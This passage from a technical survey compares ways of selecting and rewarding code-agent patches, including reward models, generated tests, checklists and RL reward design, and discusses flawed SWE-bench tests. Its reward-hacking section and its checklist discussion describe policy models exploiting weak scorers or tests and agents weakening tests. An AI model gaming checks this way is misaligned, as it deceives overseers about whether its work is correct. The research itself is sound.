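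The reward model has 14 billion parameters and, like SWE-RM, predicts YES or NO from the agent's record and patch. It was trained on 5,700 records, half of them successful.

Each selector improved on a single attempt but soon stopped benefiting from more candidates, the tests at 43.7% and the reward model at 42.8%. The combined score for patch $k$ is

$$s_k = \text{Top}_n(r_k) + t_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1. $\text{Top}_n$ keeps a score if it is among the $n$ highest and replaces it with $-\infty$ otherwise. The term $t_k$ is the number of generated tests that the patch passes, or 0 if another remaining patch passes more regression tests. The following made-up example has five patches and $n = 4$.

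| Patch | Reward model | Regression tests | Generated tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | breaks one | 8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | all pass | 7 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 0.81 | all pass | 6 | 6.81 |
| 4 | 0.62 | all pass | 7 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | all pass | 9 | excluded |

The reward model alone would select patch 1, the tests alone would select patch 5, and the two combined select patch 2. Each test is worth a full point and the reward model contributes at most one, so the reward model mainly removes the least plausible patches at the start and breaks ties at the end.

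The combination solved 51.0% of the problems. The last column shows what share of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle each method recovers.

| Selection method | Problems solved | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Regression and generated tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Reward model | 42.8% | 28% |
| Reward model and regression tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Reward model and both kinds of test | 51.0% | 55% |
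| Oracle, 26 attempts | 64.4% | 100% |

More than half of what the tests add to the reward model comes from regression tests that the project already had. The generated tests add 3.6 points, or 18 problems. Part of the regression tests' value may be specific to the benchmark, because its hidden tests include some that pass both before and after the fix, and many of those are probably the same regression tests. But a developer working on a real project also has its regression tests, so using them is fair.

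Other choices mattered less. Removing the $\text{Top}_n$ filter lowered the result to 49.8%, and using tests from Agentless, an earlier pipeline whose model writes tests without exploring the repository, lowered it to 48.8%. Additional test scripts were a better use of compute than additional patches. Starting from 16 attempts, five more raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%.

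Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran this workflow in *LatentSift* with new attempts and one set of generated tests per problem. With 16 attempts and R2E-Gym's own reward model, they got 46.6%, while Jain and colleagues report 49.4% for the same number of attempts. Using the reward model from DeepSWE, a later agent, gave 49.7%. Combining the methods seems to help, but the size of the benefit varies by a few points between runs.

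### Why each selector levels off

Jain and colleagues blame the tests' plateau on a lack of useful tests. They call a test $t$ distinguishing if the best result among the incorrect patches $P_i$ differs from the best among the correct patches $P_c$:

$$\max_{p \in P_i} \text{Pass}(p,t) \neq \max_{p \in P_c} \text{Pass}(p,t).$$

A test is toxic if some incorrect patch passes it and every correct one fails. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing. Many of the others passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many more failed even on the reference fix, usually because the test itself crashed. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up up to 10% of the tests for a small group of problems.

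The 20% figure understates the tests' strength. In the earlier example of the second-largest distinct number, the test on [10, 20, 30, 40] rejects candidate C but does not count as distinguishing, because candidate B passes it. A problem can have up to 25 incorrect patches, and a test that rejects all but one of them still doesn't count. However, the definition does count toxic tests as distinguishing, since they separate the patches, though in the wrong direction.

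Jain and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, even though only the patch determines whether the bug is gone. When they trained a version on patches without the rest of the record, best-of-26 accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They also examined one failed attempt, on the mathematics library SymPy, that the reward model had marked YES. The network's attention was highest on statements such as "Successfully reproduced the issue" and "Great! The fix works."

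That example is suggestive, but the loss of useful information could also explain the drop to 37.6%. The record includes the output of every script the agent ran, which helps show whether the patch works. A reward model that lost this output would do worse even if it had ignored the agent's opinions entirely. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to what caused a prediction. A more direct test would edit the agent's statements, leave the command output unchanged, and check whether the score changes.

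### Reward models with more training data

Shum and colleagues' results with their reward model, SWE-RM, suggest that R2E-Gym's reward model leveled off partly because it was undertrained. They trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 records and used it to select among 32 attempts by two versions of Qwen3-Coder. The other selectors in the table chose from the same attempts.

| Selector | Type | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
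|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | reward model | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | reward model | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | reward model | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM improves on a single attempt by 10.4 and 7.6 points. With the stronger policy model, three of the four older selectors did worse than submitting a single attempt. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) applied open-source selectors to 32 attempts by its own agents and also calls selection a critical bottleneck.

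The comparison favors SWE-RM in several ways. SWE-RM was trained partly on attempts by these same two policy models. It can read up to 256,000 tokens, while SWE-Gym's reward model can read only 32,000 and DeepSWE's only 76,000. Shum and colleagues also tested DeepSWE's tests and reward model only separately, although DeepSWE was designed to combine them. The table therefore supports the claim that a well-trained reward model beats older selectors of either kind, but not that it beats a combination of tests and a reward model.

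When models were trained on fewer than 5,000 records, selection accuracy could fall as the number of attempts grew, while models trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar records that get mistakenly high scores, the same mechanism that made accuracy peak and fall in the earlier calculations. R2E-Gym had only 5,700 records, which may be why its reward model stopped improving. Beyond about 25,000 records, SWE-RM's selection accuracy improved little, though its scores became better calibrated.

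As with Flash, the ratio of successful to failed records hardly affected selection among Max's attempts but changed calibration a great deal. Across five ratios, accuracy stayed between 69.4% and 71.8% with no steady trend, and it was highest at one success per four failures. The calibration error rose from 0.121 with two successes per failure to 0.541 with one success per eight failures.

Context length had a clearer effect. A reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the records, and selecting with it solved 67.4% of problems, barely better than a single attempt by Max. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of the records, and selection solved 73.0% of problems. Extending the limit to 256,000 raised this to 74.4%, although only 0.5% more records fit, so some of that gain may be noise.

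### Predicting the test report

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model to reason about the tests and write a predicted test report before giving a verdict of 1 or 0. A reward model that outputs only YES or NO skips these steps. Using the SWE-World model to choose among eight attempts raised their agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, R2E-Gym's reward model reached 59.4%, and one from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, reached 59.6%.

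These results are not comparable, because SWE-World's model is given the benchmark's hidden tests and the reference patch. Its prompt tells it to compare the candidate with the reference and work out whether each hidden test would pass. The agent never sees this material. A user with a new issue has no reference fix, and anyone who had the hidden tests could run them instead. Other experiments guard against this. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, the selectors choose from eight stored patches per problem without access to the hidden test results.

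SWE-World's result still shows how hard it is to predict execution. Even when given the tests and a correct fix, the model predicted the real outcome correctly only 75.4% of the time, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 77.0%. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples, reasoning before the prediction raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

Sun and colleagues averaged three verdicts to get finer distinctions than 0 or 1 in each attempt's final score. But they report sampling at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the averaging probably did little.

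SWE-World is better understood as a substitute for running known tests during training, when the reference fix is available and setting up thousands of projects takes a lot of resources.

### A checklist instead of tests

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for a good fix. The items cover which files should change, what the issue requires, whether the patch avoids cheating (such as weakening existing tests), and likely problems at runtime. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 reads a patch and marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met. A patch that meets items with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67.

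Every selector saw only the issue, the patch and any material prepared for the problem, such as a checklist or tests. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's record because of R2E-Gym's finding about stated reasoning. The selectors chose among the same 16 attempts by two policy models.

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
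| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Patch most similar to Claude's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgment | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist recovers more than half of the gap between a random patch and the oracle, and the generated tests recover a little over a third. Choosing the patch whose text most resembles the others does almost as well as the tests without using a model.

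The tests may look weak partly because this baseline apparently omits the regression tests that helped so much in R2E-Gym. Every patch for a problem also scored 0 if the agent failed to produce a working test file. The checklist's leads over GPT-5's direct judgment, 3.5 and 4.0 points, are not large compared with the reported uncertainty of about 2.2 points on each score, but they are more convincing because the ranking is the same with both policy models.

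Checklists written after exploring the repository did better than checklists written from the issue alone, by 4.0 points with Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points with Qwen3-Coder's. Preparing a checklist and grading 16 patches cost about 29 cents per problem, compared with 52 cents for writing and running tests. In an additional experiment, a simple combination of checklist and tests beat either one alone, which agrees with R2E-Gym.

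None of these selectors was a trained reward model, but Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to judge patches directly and another to write checklists. Selection using the checklists was much better. Because a capable model must still apply the checklists, the experiment does not cleanly compare two trained scorers of the same size.

### Reading a record can cost more than writing tests

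On short programs, CodeScaler was about ten times faster than running generated tests. At repository level, a reward model can require more computation than generated tests. Han and colleagues measured token use in the selection workflow that DeepSWE inherited from R2E-Gym. Generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per problem. The reward model then processed about 827,000 tokens to score them, and writing the tests took another 208,000. Selection therefore used more tokens than generation, and the reward model accounted for four-fifths of the selection tokens.

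Token counts somewhat overstate the reward model's running time, since a model reads tokens faster than it writes them, and they leave out the machine time needed to run the tests. But a record of about 50,000 tokens is a much larger input than a 20-line function.

Selection among 16 attempts raises DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.2% with a single attempt to 59.0%, according to figures listed by Sun and colleagues. Han and colleagues got 59.3% with the same workflow. They then replaced the first round of scoring with a filter that uses numbers the policy model had already computed while writing each attempt. The filter compares these numbers with stored examples from successful and failed attempts and discards half the candidates. This cut the tokens used for selection by 62%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 60.1%.

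### Where the training labels come from

Most of the labels behind these reward models come from tests that people wrote for real projects, though R2E-Gym is partly an exception. Its tasks come from commits (recorded changes) in a project's history, and where a commit had no suitable test, Jain and colleagues had a model write one. The model could see the reference fix while writing, and a usable test had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. AceCoder's tests had no such check against a known correct program.

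The repository results therefore provide little evidence about labels from tests with guessed expected outputs. The closest evidence is about agents rather than reward models. In R2E-Gym, an agent trained on 400 records from tasks with machine-written issues solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 records from tasks with real issues solved 28.0%.

Tests written by people also produce wrong labels, because the tests may require details that the issue never mentions. Shum and colleagues tried to limit this by dropping tasks on which no attempt succeeded, because a NO label on such tasks may only mean that the tests are unfair. However, this filter also removes tasks that are fair but very hard.

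### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The same fault affects the hidden tests that grade every result above. The audit mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The 59.4% that had serious faults come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

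In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require one particular implementation. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a diagram tool, to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the issue doesn't specify. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

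These faults lower all the scores. SWE-RM's 74.6% leaves 127 problems unsolved, and faulty tests could have caused as many as 82 of those failures. If they caused all 82, the score on the remaining 418 problems would be 89%. The same calculation raises R2E-Gym's score from 51.0% to 61%. Both adjusted scores are upper limits, since some attempts do pass faulty tests.

Comparisons between selectors are less affected, because when no patch passes a faulty test, every selector fails on that problem, and so does the oracle. The distortion comes from problems where a few patches pass because they happen to match an unstated detail. There is no reason for a test generated from the issue to favor a patch that defines `get_annotation`, but a model that saw the original fix in training might favor one. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details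 of the problem statement for some tasks. Reward models, and checklists written by a model that has memorized the fix, could therefore have an unfair advantage over generated tests, though no experiment here measures how large it is.

The faults also leave less room for selection as policy models improve. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models solved 76.1% of the problems on average, and a perfect selector would have solved 84.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training as a selector, reached 78.2%, which is 1.4 points above the best of the three models. If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable from the issue text, no system could exceed 83.6%. The best system had reached 97% by September 2026, which suggests that some systems have learned the unstated details, most likely from training data.

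Hidden tests also accept some wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's checks were wrong. At that rate, about four points of R2E-Gym's 51.0% would come from wrong patches. Such errors may explain some of the disagreements between Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists and the hidden tests. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on its checklist, GPT-5 judged 54% of the missed items to be substantive, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so this is weak evidence that the checklists were right.

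Switching benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The faults include tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which was the problem human reviewers identified most often in 9.4% of the tasks.

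*SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for evaluating tests across 619 tasks. Researchers could use it to compare generated tests and reward models on the same patches. But its correctness labels are based on the official tests, and 342 of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro.

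## Whether best-of-N predicts value as a training reward

A reward model can also help train the policy model instead of choosing among its programs. In reinforcement learning on code, the policy model writes a group of programs for a problem, usually 8 or 16, and each program receives a reward from tests or from a reward model. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. These algorithms measure each reward against the rest of the group, and the result for program $i$ is its advantage:

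$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

An update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The policy model then writes new programs, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. If every program in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy model learns nothing from that problem.

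Best-of-N experiments take far less compute than training runs, but the reward model that is best at selecting solutions often isn't the best one to use as a training reward.

### Two scorers with the same selection gain

The clearest case comes from the work on SWE-RM, the reward model for repository-level tasks. Shum and colleagues trained two early versions, A and B, on 20,000 records each. On SWE-bench Verified, selecting with A gained 4.7 points over a single attempt and selecting with B gained 4.5, a difference of one task in 500. They then used each version as the reward in a training run. The policy model improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

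A did better than B on two other measurements. Its AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's. The AUC gap is large for this kind of model. When Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures, the source of the tasks and the models that wrote the attempts, AUC on a given policy model's attempts changed by less than 0.05.

A and B also differed in their training data. A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several models' attempts at tasks from several collections. B's data had one success for every four failures and came only from Claude's attempts at tasks from one collection. The policy model being trained was a Qwen model, and B's data included no attempts by Qwen models. The case therefore shows that equal selection gains don't guarantee equal value in training, but it doesn't show whether the difference came from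 AUC, calibration or exposure to Qwen attempts.

### What the top candidate hides

Suppose a policy model makes four attempts at a problem and two are correct. The table gives the scores from three invented reward models, with the resulting advantages in brackets.

| Attempt | Scorer X | Scorer Y | Scorer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 (+1.13) | 0.90 (+0.97) | 0.99 (+1.13) |
| 2 (correct) | 0.80 (+0.85) | 0.10 (−1.62) | 0.98 (+0.85) |
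| 3 (wrong) | 0.20 (−0.85) | 0.80 (+0.65) | 0.92 (−0.85) |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.10 (−1.13) | 0.60 (0.00) | 0.91 (−1.13) |

Every scorer ranks attempt 1 highest, so best-of-4 selection succeeds with all of them. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks highest, but training uses all four scores. Training with X makes both correct attempts more likely and both wrong ones less likely. Training with Y makes wrong attempt 3 more likely, and its largest effect is to make correct attempt 2 less likely. On this problem, X has an AUC of 1 and Y has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

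In records from a training run, Zhu and colleagues found 166 groups in which CodeScaler gave its lowest score to a correct program. The responses containing these programs were about half as long as the incorrect responses that came last in other groups. Such an error does no harm in best-of-N selection as long as another correct program comes first, but in training it pushes the policy model away from short, correct answers.

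Z is badly calibrated. It scores every attempt above 0.9 although half are wrong, so its calibration error is 0.45, three times X's 0.15. It still produces exactly the same advantages as X, because subtracting the mean removes the inflation and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the narrow spread. Poor calibration harms this kind of training only if it distorts the scores differently for different attempts at the same problem.

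Shum and colleagues give calibration a larger role, arguing that a perfectly calibrated scorer produces, on average, the same update as the true labels. That can't hold in general, because a scorer that gives 0.5 to every attempt is perfectly calibrated if half of them succeed, but all its advantages are zero. Their derivation also treats the raw score as the reward, whereas their training runs used advantages computed within each group.

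The argument for AUC is stronger, since a wrong attempt that outscores a correct one always gets the larger advantage. But Shum and colleagues compute a single AUC over all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks. A scorer can do well partly by recognizing easy tasks, which does not help it rank attempts at the same task. Computing AUC separately for each task would better match what training uses.

### Worse selectors, better policies

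Zhu and colleagues used five reward models both to select programs and to train a policy model. In the next table, the selection column gives average best-of-8 accuracy on programs written by ReasonFlux-Coder-7B. The training column gives the average accuracy of a single program written by Qwen3-8B-Base after training with that reward model on DeepCoder's problems. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 24.96% before training. CodeScaler-8B's selection average includes LiveBench, but the averages for Skywork and AceCodeRM-7B do not. Without LiveBench, CodeScaler-8B's average is 42.88%, still the highest of the five.

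| Reward model | Best-of-8 selection | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

Skywork is slightly better than AceCodeRM-7B at best-of-N selection, but the policy model trained with it scores 3.9 points lower than the one trained with AceCodeRM-7B. The two smaller versions of CodeScaler are worse than AceCodeRM-7B at selection but produce better policy models. The rank correlation between selection and training results is only 0.1, although five models are too few to estimate it well.

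This evidence is weaker because Skywork's lead in selection is small, and AceCodeRM-7B selected better on programs by two other policy models. A safer conclusion is that two reward models roughly equal at selection produced policy models of very different quality when used for training.

The CodeScaler models also had an advantage as training rewards that they lacked in best-of-N selection. Their training pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base during its training on DeepCoder, the same policy model and problems as in this experiment, so the reward models had already learned from programs much like the ones they had to score.

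A third complication is that CodeScaler's training runs included two safeguards that the runs with the other reward models apparently lacked. Broken code automatically fails when it is run on tests, but a reward model may give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a response a reward of 0 unless it contains a single block of code that Python can parse. In the CodeScaler runs, the share of invalid responses reached 30–37% before falling to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy model and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

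A reward of 0 is a penalty only if valid programs score higher, and a raw Bradley-Terry score can be negative. The other safeguard converts the raw score $z$ of each valid program to

$$f(z) = \ln(1 + e^z),$$

which is always positive. A raw score of −3 becomes 0.05, so even a poor program beats an invalid one. High scores hardly change. CodeScaler's average score for correct programs, 10.94, stays at 10.94, and its average for incorrect ones moves from 3.77 to 3.79.

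Adding both safeguards to Skywork raised its policy model's score from 29.3% to 32.0%. That is still below AceCodeRM-7B's 33.2%, so the reversal between those two remains. But CodeScaler-1.7B's 2.2-point lead over AceCodeRM-7B is smaller than Skywork's 2.7-point gain, so the safeguards could account for all of it. CodeScaler-4B's 4.0-point lead is harder to explain this way.

### Learned rewards compared with test rewards

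AceCoder offers the most direct comparison for synthetic tests because it derived both rewards from the same tests. Zeng and colleagues trained policy models with AceCodeRM-7B as the reward and, in separate runs, with the test results themselves, giving 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They used the quarter of their questions with the lowest and most variable pass rates and sampled eight programs per question. The scores are averages over the nine benchmark settings from the best-of-N experiments.

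| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM-7B | Synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The learned reward does slightly better than the tests in the first row and worse in the other two. The only large difference is for the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Both rewards raised its HumanEval+ score, from 53.0% to 75.6% with the reward model and 78.0% with the tests. Much of that gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form. On LiveCodeBench and the full BigCodeBench, the reward model lowered the score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, while the tests raised BigCodeBench by about 3 points and left LiveCodeBench nearly unchanged.

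AceCodeRM-7B raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's score by 2.6 points when it selected among 64 programs, but by only 0.1 when it supplied the training reward. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their gains from reinforcement learning are smaller than those from selection.

CodeScaler reports the opposite result. Zhu and colleagues trained two policy models on each of three datasets, using either the dataset's own tests or CodeScaler-8B as the reward. Of the three, DeepCoder has verified tests, while KodCode and rStar-Coder have synthetic ones.

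| Dataset | Qwen3-8B-Base: tests | CodeScaler | Qwen3-14B-Base: tests | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStar-Coder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler beats the tests in all six comparisons, with leads of 1.55 and 4.23 points on DeepCoder. It also leads on KodCode and rStar-Coder, so familiarity with DeepCoder's problems can't fully explain its advantage. But the 4.23-point lead is probably inflated. On MBPP, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepCoder's tests scored 75.5%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way, which suggests an unlucky run. Without MBPP, the lead is 3.6 points.

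These results may reflect faster learning rather than a higher limit on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues stopped the runs at 250 steps, and when they continued one CodeScaler run to 650 steps, accuracy kept rising. A longer run with test rewards might have matched CodeScaler's accuracy. CodeScaler also needed an earlier 250-step run with test rewards to supply its training pairs, and the comparison does not count those steps.

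AceCodeRM-7B did worse than the verified tests, by 3.8 points with the smaller policy model and 0.95 with the larger. With the larger model, it matched the tests on LiveCodeBench and beat them on MBPP, but fell 7.4 points behind on Codeforces. Its training questions were short exercises that a single function could answer, so it got little training on contest problems.

A reward model needs no tests for new problems, so Zhu and colleagues also added 20,000 machine-written problems without tests to DeepCoder's 24,000. The policy model trained with CodeScaler on the combined set reached 39.60%. The paper presents this as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model, but the added problems account for only 1.04 of those points.

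Rishubi's *CodeRM-NT* describes another scorer that uses no tests, even in its own training. It is a reward model trained on ratings from a search over many possible programs, guided by a language model acting as a judge. Training with it beat training on synthetic tests for all five policy models listed, but by an average of only 0.1 to 1.0 points. In the 30 individual comparisons, CodeRM-NT won 19, lost 8 and tied 3, so the description "consistently outperforms" is too strong. Since synthetic tests did not supply its labels, its results provide little evidence about how useful such labels are.

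### A reward model added to tests

SWE-RM's result is about combining the two kinds of reward. Shum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on repository tasks, with 16 attempts per task. With $s$ as SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the combined reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the attempt passed the tests,} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if it was unfinished,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

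An attempt that fails the tests never receives a higher reward than one that passes, so the reward model's score only ranks attempts with the same outcome. The score matters most when all 16 attempts finish and fail. Tests alone would provide no training signal for such a group, but the combined reward still favors some attempts over others. That signal comes entirely from the reward model, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences in its scores.

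The policy model scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with the combined reward and 51.8% when trained with tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. Part of this gap could come from the penalty for unfinished attempts, which the tests-only reward seems to have lacked. With SWE-RM alone, the policy model improved faster at first but ended up weaker than with the combined reward. The next table shows results on four other benchmarks.

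| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, and combining them worked best everywhere. The last row uses a third scorer, not A or B, which Shum and colleagues describe as similar in selection but worse in AUC and calibration. Training with it produced a much weaker policy model, which supports the earlier finding. But this scorer was trained on only 5,000 records, against about 100,000 for SWE-RM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration either.

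### How little a small gain proves

Synthetic tests can also work well as a direct reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps with trusted tests, and again with tests written by their 4-billion-parameter test generator. The two runs produced similar improvements in coding, test writing and best-of-16 selection.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four policy models on 1,438 hard AceCoder questions. One reward was the pass rate on the synthetic tests. Another was the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely defects and poor style. Pylint doesn't run the code or take the problem as input, so its score doesn't measure whether a program solves the problem. The table shows average scores across HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

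| Policy model | Before training | Synthetic tests | Pylint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 53.9 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Dream-Coder-7B | 58.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 |

The synthetic tests did better than Pylint for one model, worse for two, and about the same for Seed-Coder. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right, so they may respond to rewards differently. Running the tests roughly doubled training time for the two conventional models.

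If a reward that ignores the problem can add one or two points, a gain of that size is poor evidence that a reward identifies correct programs. This applies to most of AceCoder's differences and all of CodeRM-NT's. A Pylint run would be an easy control to add to future comparisons.

### Reward hacking

Any imperfect reward model gives high scores to some wrong programs. Best-of-N selection encounters these programs only when they happen to appear in a fixed sample, but training makes high-scoring programs more common with every update, so a rare error can spread through the policy model's output within a few hundred steps. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a natural explanation for why some reward models work well for selection but poorly as training rewards, since the policy model doesn't adapt to the scorer in a best-of-N experiment.

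Zeng and colleagues offer this explanation for their base model's weaker result with AceCodeRM-7B, but they did not test it. They would need to show that the reward model's score kept rising during training while the share of correct programs stalled or fell. Without both measurements, a reward model that was inaccurate from the start would explain the result equally well.

Zhu and colleagues plotted CodeScaler's average score and the policy model's accuracy over 650 steps, with a check every 50 steps. The two rose together, which is good evidence against serious reward hacking in that run. They also take a rise in the average score from 1.73 to 8.82 over 200 steps as a sign of healthy training. This argument is weaker, because a policy model that was exploiting the scorer would also earn rising scores.

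Other failures in their experiments don't clearly fit the explanation. On the set of 44,000 problems, training with Skywork collapsed as responses became extremely long, but Skywork's scores fell rapidly too. A policy model exploiting Skywork should have earned higher scores, so this looks more like general instability. With AceCodeRM-7B, accuracy declined throughout training. That would fit reward hacking if the reward model's scores were rising, but Zhu and colleagues don't report whether they were.

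CodeScaler's training pairs include mismatched programs as a defense against neat but irrelevant code. Without these, the model separated matching from mismatched programs with an AUC of 0.911. Adding them to 30% of the samples raised the AUC to 0.990, and going to 50% brought no further improvement. The defense works on prepared examples, but no training run without it shows whether a policy model would have found the exploit.

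A policy model can also exploit weak tests. In one rStar-Coder problem, the input can be any number from 3 to 30, but the synthetic tests stop at 9. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that tries every possible arrangement. It passes all the tests but would take far too long on larger inputs. A policy model trained on this problem would get full reward for writing such a program.

### Pass rate or all-pass reward

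A reward, like a label, can be based on whether a program passes every test or on the fraction of tests it passes. An all-pass reward provides no training signal when every program in the group fails at least one test, which is common on hard problems. A pass-rate reward still separates a program that passes 80% of the tests from one that passes 10%, so it seems reasonable to expect it to help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no lasting benefit from the pass-rate reward. They trained three policy models for 768 steps on 3,521 problems, with 16 programs per problem, changing only the reward. To check that the result did not depend on GRPO, they repeated one comparison with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The scores are averages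 over two benchmarks with 403 problems in total. Each cell gives the all-pass result first, then the pass-rate result.

| Policy model | Algorithm | Single program | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

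For a single program, training on all-pass and training on pass rates give nearly the same score, except with Qwen3-4B, where all-pass leads by 2.2 points. For 16 programs, all-pass leads in every comparison, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The 16-program score is the oracle score, which is the highest a selector could reach, so training on pass rates slightly lowers that limit.

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, pass-rate rewards sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from pass-rate to all-pass rewards after 256 steps.

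The pass-rate rewards were detailed, but they did not consistently move the policy model toward correct programs. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no program in the group was fully correct, applied the small update that the pass rates implied, and checked whether a known correct program had become more likely. On average, its likelihood barely changed, because the updates from individual programs pointed in opposite directions and largely canceled out.

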